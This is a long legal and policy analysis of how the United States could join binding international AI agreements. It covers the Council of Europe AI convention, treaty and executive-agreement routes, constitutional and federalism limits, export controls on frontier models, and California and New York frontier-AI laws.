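The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. Three months must then pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. News outlets have reported no further ratifications since.

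The EU ratified the convention in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Four more ratifications are needed, and they would have to arrive by the end of February 2027 for the convention to be in force when the Geneva summit opens on 21 June.

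That would require ratification to speed up suddenly. Britain, Norway and Iceland signed on the first day and have not ratified. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit, and Switzerland, the Geneva host, signed in March 2025. The two latest signatories, North Macedonia and Albania, signed in May and June 2026. North Macedonia's justice minister said that an analysis of what ratification would involve was still to come, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

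The treaty database contradicts claims that the treaty is already in force. It shows no ratification by Britain or Norway, and it does not list France because the EU signed on behalf of its members. One such claim appears in an update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, which says that all three countries had ratified and that the convention would take effect on 1 November 2025.

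The United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, and the database lists no further US action. The United States has not renounced its signature, so it still has a signatory's limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. One of Hoxtell's interviewees thought ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration, and the record since then contains no evidence to the contrary.

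### A loophole, or the price of American participation

Human rights groups mostly saw the compromise as a loophole. Karine Caunes of CAIDP, an AI policy campaign group, said the text "did not fully reach" the systems with the greatest impact, those in the private sector. AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, had warned during the talks that the options under discussion would largely exclude companies. Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists add that the exemptions for security, defence and research leave out fields where AI matters a great deal. They argue that if most AI that affects people's rights comes from companies, a treaty that lets governments choose how to treat companies cannot reliably protect those rights.

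Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* attributes the compromise to the need to keep the support of Canada, Japan and the United States. On this view, Washington would never have signed a stricter treaty, so it would not have applied to companies in the United States anyway. According to the explanatory report, governments that choose other measures are also expected to go further as their regulation of the private sector develops.

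Stoyanova defends the convention differently, arguing that its general wording need not mean weak duties, because governments must read it together with human rights law, which already obliges them to protect people from some harms caused by private actors. This is a good argument for Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can develop such duties, but a weak one for the United States, which is outside that court's jurisdiction.

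So far the compromise has done little to achieve its aim. Negotiators weakened the text to gain American participation, but the United States has signed the convention without ratifying it. Britain, Canada and Japan, which backed the American position, have not ratified it either. The EU gave up little because it has the AI Act. The weaker text mainly hurts people in countries without such a law, where the convention might have been the main source of rules for companies. The best remaining argument for the compromise is that a later American administration could seek to ratify the existing text without renegotiating it.

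### What American companies would owe if Washington ratified tomorrow

American companies would have no obligations under the convention immediately after the United States ratified it. The American ratification would be the second of the five needed for the convention to take effect, and three Council of Europe members would still have to ratify it.

Once in force, the convention would most clearly affect government contractors. The United States would have to apply it to AI that companies run on behalf of public authorities, which, according to the explanatory report, includes work under public contracts. A company that screened benefit claims for a federal agency could expect contract terms on documentation, risk assessment and complaints. Systems for defence or national security would be exempt. The convention also covers regional and local authorities, so contractors working for states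 and cities could be affected unless the United States made the reservation available to federal states.

For the rest of their business, the companies' duties would depend on the American declaration. If the government chose "other appropriate measures", it could cite existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, as well as voluntary industry commitments. OpenAI or Anthropic would then have no new legal duty when selling a model to the public. The treaty's articles, which require each "Party" to adopt or maintain measures, are unlikely to be self-executing.

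A declaration like Norway's would go further by requiring the federal government to make sure that private developers met standards on transparency, accountability and risk management, with testing before release where appropriate. Existing law might cover part of this, but a general testing or documentation rule for private developers would probably need a new statute. Congress had not passed one when Biden's negotiators refused to accept such duties.

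## The ways the United States can bind itself

Most American international agreements never go to the Senate. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith found in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020) that only about 6% of those made between the late 1930s and January 2017 were treaties in the American sense, which require the Senate's consent. The rest were executive agreements, so a president who wanted to join an AI agreement would have several routes. But the quick routes depend on powers Congress has already granted, and it has granted few over frontier developers.

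### Four routes to consent

For a Senate treaty, the executive branch negotiates and signs a text, and the president sends it to the Senate. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, which means 67 if all 100 attend. The House has no vote. The Senate can attach conditions that the president must accept to ratify the treaty, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for Congress.

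The Senate can take weeks or decades to approve a treaty. In 2022 it approved the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO within a month of signature, by 95 votes to 1. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the Senate did not approve it until 1986, and the country did not ratify it until 1988, when Congress passed the implementing law. Presidents now send the Senate few treaties. Hathaway and colleagues give averages of about 23 a year under Bill Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and five under Barack Obama. Donald Trump submitted five in total in his first three and a half years.

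Congress can also approve a finished agreement by ordinary statute, which takes a majority in each house and the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate. The United States joined the North American trade agreement NAFTA this way, and later its replacement, the USMCA, which Congress approved 14 months after signature. Trade deals have had a special procedure that prevents senators from blocking a vote, but an AI agreement would not have one unless Congress created it. Congress has also used this method outside trade, to approve a 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons. This is the least common route, but it has one large advantage for AI, because a single bill could approve the agreement and impose the duties on companies.

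The third route needs no new vote, because Congress has authorised the agreement in advance. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets the executive branch make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. Hathaway and colleagues sued for the memos in which the State Department explains to Congress the legal basis of executive agreements, and obtained 5,689 of them, covering 1989 to 2017. About 44% cited a law that expressly allowed the agreement. Another 32% cited weaker authority, such as a power to negotiate or cooperate with foreign governments, and 17% cited laws that, in the researchers' view, gave no authority for the agreement. An earlier treaty can also authorise an agreement, but no treaty in force for the United States deals with AI.

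An AI agreement would probably rest on one of the weaker legal authorities. Officials could cite a statute that puts the Secretary of State in charge of major science and technology agreements. The memos cite this statute 239 times. Hathaway and colleagues concluded that it lets the government negotiate such agreements but does not clearly let it conclude them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the executive branch can conclude an international agreement that Congress has not specifically authorised. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, argued that it can if the agreement fits existing law and needs no further legislation. He was defending a 2011 agreement against counterfeiting. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith reject his argument, because an agreement can be consistent with a law that gives no one permission to make it. Their constitutional argument is stronger, but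 presidents have usually got their way, since few people can show the kind of injury needed to sue. When opponents of NAFTA sued, a federal appeals court held that the choice between a Senate treaty and an ordinary statute was a political question that judges could not answer.

Finally, a president can make a sole executive agreement, which rests only on the powers the Constitution gives the office. Presidents have used such agreements to recognise foreign governments, arrange ceasefires and settle financial claims between countries. Hathaway and colleagues found that 374 of the memos they obtained (6.6%) cited the Constitution alone. The Supreme Court has called even the long-established power to settle claims "narrow and strictly limited", and none of these powers covers regulating a domestic industry.

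The State Department lists eight factors for choosing between a Senate treaty and an executive agreement. They include whether the agreement is meant to affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation and what Congress prefers. A strict AI agreement would affect state laws and need new legislation, so the department's guidance would point towards the Senate or Congress.

| Route | Votes needed | Speed once the text is agreed | Who can end it | How often the US uses it |
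|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | A month to several decades | In practice, the president alone | About 6% of all agreements, late 1930s to January 2017 |
| Approval by ordinary statute | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | 14 months for the USMCA | The president can probably give notice; only Congress can repeal the statute | The rarest form of executive agreement |
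| Existing statutory authority | None | Days to months | Any president | 44% of reported executive agreements, 1989 to 2017, or 76% counting weaker authority |
| President's own powers | None | Can be immediate | Any president | 6.6% of reported executive agreements, 1989 to 2017 |

The two-thirds Senate vote needed to join a treaty does little to keep the United States in it. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he needed the Senate's consent. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration gave notice that it would leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The exit takes effect a year later, according to the UN notice *United States of America* (2026). Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals, and in 2023 it passed a law forbidding the president to leave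 NATO without Senate approval or an act of Congress.

If Congress has passed a statute to carry out a treaty, the statute remains in force when a president withdraws from the treaty, and companies still have to obey it.

### Why Medellín v. Texas matters for companies

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, though a treaty on consular relations required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken that treaty in the cases of Medellín and about 50 other Mexicans, and had to review their convictions. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

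In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. All the justices accepted that international law required the United States to comply with the International Court of Justice's ruling. But the majority held that American judges could not enforce it, because the treaties behind it were not self-executing. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise of later action by governments, not an instruction to domestic courts. It also held that the president could not turn such a promise into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach.

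An AI treaty would probably not be enforceable in American courts until Congress passed a law to carry it out. A sentence such as "each Party shall require developers to test their models" calls for later government action, much as the UN Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" does. The Senate can remove any doubt, and often does, by declaring when it approves a treaty that the text is not self-executing.

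More precise treaty wording would only partly solve the problem, because a testing rule also needs money and penalties. Lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot appropriate federal money or create a crime without legislation from Congress. A duty on companies will therefore almost always need a statute, or an agency regulation under an existing one.

### Mercury: joining on the strength of existing law

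The United States can join a treaty quickly when the implementing law already exists, as it did with the Minamata Convention on Mercury. Governments adopted the convention on 10 October 2013. The United States signed it and deposited its acceptance 27 days later, on 6 November, according to the EPA's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*. IISD (2013) reported that it was the first country to complete both steps. It did so without a Senate vote.

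The Minamata Convention requires governments to restrict mercury in products, control emissions from sources such as coal-fired power plants, and phase out mercury mining within 15 years. Yet the State Department said the United States could meet these duties "under existing legislative and regulatory authority", in a statement quoted by UNEP (2013), the UN's environment programme. The Environmental Protection Agency had finished its mercury rules for power plants under the Clean Air Act the year before, and a 2008 statute had already banned most exports of the metal. American companies therefore had little new to do, and their legal duties came from American law.

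The United States could join an AI agreement the same way it joined the mercury treaty only if the agreement's requirements went no further than existing American law. Congress has passed nothing like the Clean Air Act for frontier models. If it did, a later president could use that law to join an international agreement within weeks, and the hard vote would be on the domestic bill. The United States joined the mercury treaty quickly in 2013, but governments had been working on the treaty since 2009.

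### Paris: in, out, in, out

Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking Congress. His officials argued that existing law was enough, partly because the agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target and does not legally require the country to meet it. On the last day of the talks, American negotiators found that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and they had it changed to "should". A binding target would have strengthened the case for a Senate vote, which Obama was unlikely to win.

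Presidents also made the next three changes, on dates given by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, gave formal notice in November 2019 and completed the exit on 4 November 2020. Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States was back in by 19 February 2021. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect on 27 January 2026.

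Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took almost his whole term because a country can give notice only after it has been a party for three years, and must then wait another year. By 2025 the three years had passed, so only the final year applied. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets a party leave on three months' notice. Negotiators who expect American policy to change with each election can therefore gain some stability from a long exit period, although a government that wants to leave may stop cooperating well before its membership ends.

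The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by presidential action, without Congress. The agreement's binding parts mostly concern procedure, such as submitting a target and reporting on progress. A president could probably join an AI agreement that similarly required national plans and regular reports, but it would do little to bind developers.

### Powers that already reach AI developers

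Without a new statute, an AI agreement would have to rest on older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Export controls are the strongest candidate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad. The department can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. Lawfare notes that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a normal regulation needs.

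On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic of export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to them. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said that it could not block access for foreigners alone at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

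The restrictions were short-lived. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models after a review with the company, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

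Commerce had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Its legal basis is also doubtful. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously covers every foreigner. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

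Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection, that someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large enough collection of answers, a technique called distillation. But export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the controls on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department dropped the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to rule.

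The United States could use export controls to implement an agreement about who abroad may use a powerful model, or which countries may receive the chips to train one. Export controls would be a poor basis for domestic rules. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users in time, and a developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving its American users.

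The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, is a better fit for reporting. It lets the president prioritise defence orders and collect information about industries that matter to national security. The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Act and covered training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to collect these reports every quarter. It had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so an agreement that relied on them could lose its legal basis without anyone deciding to break it.

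The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A purely American developer with American customers would therefore be largely outside the Act's scope. The Treasury has used the Act to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. But the Act does not let the president restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and Harvard Law Review describes it as an even weaker basis than export controls for limiting access to models.

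### The June order on early access

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

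Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Trump could not have created one simply by leaving that sentence out. As Just Security argued, he would have needed a new law from Congress or authority from an existing statute, which the order does not cite.

The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it "voluntary" in name only, because officials had just shown what they could do to Anthropic. This view has some support, since OpenAI also limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. But a developer that refuses to take part breaks no law, and the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework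 means for China* (2026). If the United States promised other governments that it would test every frontier model before release, it would need companies to keep cooperating.

### An imagined agreement to report incidents

Suppose a group of countries agrees that each "shall require" frontier developers to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, and shall share the reports with the others. The text defines an incident and names the authority that receives the reports, so it would pass the tests for a binding document that covers private firms.

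A president could not carry out the whole agreement on his own constitutional authority. He could promise that the government would warn other countries about incidents it learned of, since that is ordinary diplomacy, but he could not order OpenAI to report incidents to the government. Without the "shall require" provision, the agreement would resemble a binding version of the US-China incident channel.

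A president could use existing statutes to make the agreement somewhat more binding on companies. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to demand information from developers, and a similar order could require them to report incidents. A company might object that Congress meant the Act for surveys of industrial capacity, not for a permanent safety regime. If judges accepted the order, the agreement would bind companies until the Act lapsed or a president revoked the order. Revoking it would free the companies immediately, but the United States would still owe its partners the reports until it left the agreement.

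Congress could make the agreement binding on developers with a short statute that approved it, created the reporting duty and set penalties. A treaty approved by the Senate would also work, but only if Congress passed much the same statute to implement it. The Senate would then need a two-thirds vote for the treaty as well as a majority for the bill, and the treaty would not add to developers' obligations.

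### An imagined agreement to license training

A second agreement could require each party to forbid unlicensed training runs above a set size and to refuse licences to developers that fail agreed safety tests. This goes much further, because it stops companies from doing something that is now legal.

A president could not ban unlicensed AI training without authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without such authority, even to keep weapons production going during the Korean War. A president imposing a training ban by decree would have a weaker case than Truman did.

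Existing statutes would not make the agreement binding on American industry either. Export controls do not apply to a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff, because it exports nothing. Many developers employ foreign engineers, and the government could require these employers to meet certain standards before the engineers are given access to technology, but that would fall far short of a national licensing system. The Defense Production Act lets the president gather information and direct supplies towards defence, and using it to hold back a whole industry would reverse its purpose. Judges also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of such economic importance.

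The agreement would therefore stall until Congress passed a licensing statute that provided for an agency, a budget, penalties and a way for companies to appeal. Congress could approve the agreement in the same bill by ordinary majorities, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. If the agreement went to the Senate as a treaty instead, it would need a two-thirds vote there, and Congress would still have to pass the statute.

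Senators might still insist on a treaty if the licences covered military models. A 1961 law forbids the executive branch from limiting American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except through a treaty or further legislation. Congress used ordinary legislation to approve a weapons agreement with the Soviet Union in 1972. But when the Senate approved several later arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider such limits only as treaties, which need a two-thirds vote.

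## Whether the states and the Constitution stand in the way

Another objection to a binding AI agreement is that American federalism rules one out. The argument has three premises:

1. The Constitution leaves most regulation of local business and safety to the states, so a treaty cannot take it over.
2. Washington cannot order state officials to enforce a treaty.
3. States have their own AI laws, so no federal negotiator can promise other countries a single American rule.

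Supreme Court rulings contradict the claim about reserved powers. The claim about state officials is correct but matters little for an industry with a handful of large companies. The claim about state laws holds only until Congress passes a national statute.

### Birds, treaties and the Tenth Amendment

Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties and federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them. But a treaty that is not self-executing displaces state law only after Congress implements it, as the Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas. The implementing statute then preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it.

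The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Missouri relied on it in a dispute about migratory birds. Two federal district courts had held that Congress lacked the power to pass an early statute protecting the birds, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland*. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain, which handled Canada's foreign policy, and in 1918 Congress passed a similar law to carry it out. Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, arguing that a state had the right to regulate game within its borders.

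The Supreme Court ruled against Missouri by seven votes to two in 1920 (Wilson, 2022, *Missouri v. Holland*). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes found no "invisible radiation" from the Tenth Amendment that could block a treaty. According to the official summary in U.S. Reports (*Missouri v. Holland*), where states' reserved rights are concerned, the treaty power extends beyond what Congress could do without a treaty.

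Critics have objected to this ruling ever since, because it seems to let a president and two-thirds of the Senate enlarge Congress's powers by making a treaty. In 1954 a constitutional amendment to restrict international agreements fell one vote short in the Senate.

Congress would not need *Missouri v. Holland* to carry out an AI agreement, however. Since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has read Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly than the judges in the early bird cases did. A frontier developer buys chips from other states and countries and sells its models nationwide, so Congress could regulate it without a treaty, even if the Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*.

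### The narrow ruling in Bond v. United States

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on her best friend's doorknob, car door and mailbox after discovering that her husband had made the friend pregnant. The friend burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains that the treaty requires governments to stop private parties from using chemical weapons, but applies to people like Bond only through the statute.

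Bond argued that the treaty power could not justify a federal prosecution for a local assault. In 2014 all nine justices voted to reverse her conviction, but the majority did not decide that question. It held that Congress had not made clear that the statute covered "a purely local crime", in the words of the opinion reproduced by Justia. Three justices would have held that the treaty power did not allow the prosecution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Court did not consider whether the commerce power could have supported the prosecution.

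The ruling therefore left *Missouri v. Holland* in place and required Congress to be clear when it wants a law that implements a treaty to intrude on matters the states usually handle. *Bond, Clear Statement Requirements, and Political Process* (Bradley, 2014) notes that the Court had developed this rule for purely domestic laws and now extended it to laws that implement treaties. A statute that defined frontier developers by computing power and revenue would easily meet this standard. Prosecutors would have more trouble using a statute that copied a treaty's vague ban on "misuse of AI" against a local fraudster.

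### Washington cannot conscript state officials

In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. Congress could regulate gun sales, but it could not make state and local officers carry out the regulation. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied this rule, which lawyers call the anti-commandeering rule, to state legislatures. A federal law had forbidden states to authorise sports betting, and the Court held that Congress may not tell a legislature which laws to pass or not to pass.

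The Court has never decided whether a treaty could override the rule, so a careful drafter would assume that it could not. On that assumption, Congress could not make California's Office of Emergency Services inspect AI laboratories because the United States had promised inspections to Britain or China. It would have to give the job to a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement. A House draft of June 2026 would have given the center $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

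Congress can also offer states money to cooperate. To join a 2007 treaty on collecting child support across borders, the United States needed matching laws in every state. In 2014 Congress made federal child support funding depend on states passing those laws, and the country ratified the treaty in 2016. That approach makes sense when thousands of county offices handle the cases, but a federal office would be a simpler way to oversee a few large AI companies.

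### Constitutional rights, and whether a model is speech

A treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England, and a US military court tried her without a jury under an executive agreement with Britain. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the military could not try her this way. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, said that no agreement with another country could free the government from the Constitution's limits, and the Court has since treated this as settled.

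When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required inspectors to have a search warrant if the owner of an American site refused them entry. An AI agreement verified by inspecting data centres would need a similar procedure.

The outcome of free speech challenges is harder to predict. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block a Colorado law that required AI developers to guard against discrimination. It argued that complying would mean retraining Grok to express the state's idea of fairness, and that the law's disclosure duties forced it to speak, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado has since rewritten the law, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. But the First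 Amendment also limits Congress, so a company could make the same argument against a federal statute that implemented a treaty.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's weights or its answers count as speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects software source code, in a case about export rules for encryption. But people read and write source code, and nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. In a 2025 suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

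Rules on securing model weights against theft, or on reporting incidents to the government in confidence, would probably survive a First Amendment challenge because they govern conduct and the disclosure of facts. Duties to publish opinions are more likely to be struck down. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A published assessment of catastrophic risk is more technical, but a developer could object that it also involves contested judgements.

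A licence requirement for releasing a model would face the strongest challenge, since courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. The government would answer that it was licensing a dangerous product. It would have the better argument if the licence depended on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, but its argument would be much weaker if officials objected to the political content of the model's output.

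### How earlier treaties dealt with federalism

The United States has joined many treaties on subjects that states also regulate, often attaching a reservation or an understanding (a statement of how it interprets the treaty).

When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, in 1992, it added an understanding about federalism. The federal government would implement the covenant "to the extent that it exercises legislative and judicial jurisdiction" over the subject, and state and local governments would implement the rest. On matters under state jurisdiction, the federal government promised only to take "measures appropriate to the Federal system" so that the states could act, without guaranteeing that they would.

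The word "exercises" would matter in an AI treaty because Congress has the power to regulate frontier developers but has mostly not used it. A later administration could argue that the federal government was not exercising jurisdiction over AI safety, so the duty had passed to the states. Partners who want a firm commitment should ask for "may exercise" instead, or for a list of articles that the understanding does not affect.

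Some statements of this kind are narrower. The United States joined the UN convention against organised crime in 2005 with a reservation explaining that federal criminal law does not reach certain purely local conduct. That left a small gap, because most organised crime crosses state lines, and the gap would be even smaller for frontier AI.

A federalism clause does not always satisfy senators. In 2012 they voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on disability rights, short of the two-thirds required, even with a federalism reservation attached. Opponents warned that the convention would threaten American sovereignty and parents' right to teach children at home.

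Governments have to add these statements when they ratify, because they cannot use federalism to excuse a breach afterwards. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country cannot justify breaking a treaty by citing its own law.

### The state laws that already bind frontier developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most important state laws on frontier models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described the California law as a new baseline for transparency when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's is in force now.

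The table follows the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| "Large" developers, with extra duties | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | The same |
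| Safety plan | Large developers publish a plan, follow it and review it yearly | The same, with a more detailed description |
| New models | All publish a basic report; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having reason to believe one occurred |
| Danger to life | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
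| Civil penalties for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Neither law requires a licence or sets a safety test that a model must pass.

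Under state law, a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan can be fined. If it writes a promise from an AI summit into that plan, the promise becomes enforceable until the developer changes the plan, which it can do by publishing a justification. The plan must also explain how the company takes account of international standards. In California, officials must consider such standards each year when they recommend changes to the law's definitions. A summit that produced a good technical standard could therefore influence what American companies do without any federal action.

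California has kept adding to its rules. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws on who may audit AI systems, though they don't require developers to have an audit. Days later he ordered officials to speed up the work, and his order raised the possibility of placing independent inspectors inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

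### The White House against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers "onerous". The order told the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge these laws, and told the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order could not block states.

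DeSantis was right about the law. Preemption normally needs a federal statute, or a regulation or treaty with the force of law, and the order is none of these. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to sue states, but Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating it did not change any company's obligations. The task force has to persuade judges, and CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that its planned arguments include that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. SB 53 has little to conflict with, because there are no federal rules for frontier safety. When the department joined xAI's case against Colorado, it argued instead that the state's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

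Political pressure has worked better in at least one state. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on frontier models was "unfixable", and the bill died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce it.

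California has openly mocked Trump's renaming of AI. After he ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence", Newsom signed an order declaring that its name in California would be "Artificial Intelligence", according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could settle the dispute but has not. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed that December.

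The current proposal is more serious because it would replace state duties with federal ones. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In July the safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold to publish information, report incidents and submit to outside review. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

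Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that does not pass by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again, with Democratic majorities in both houses and Trump still able to veto it.

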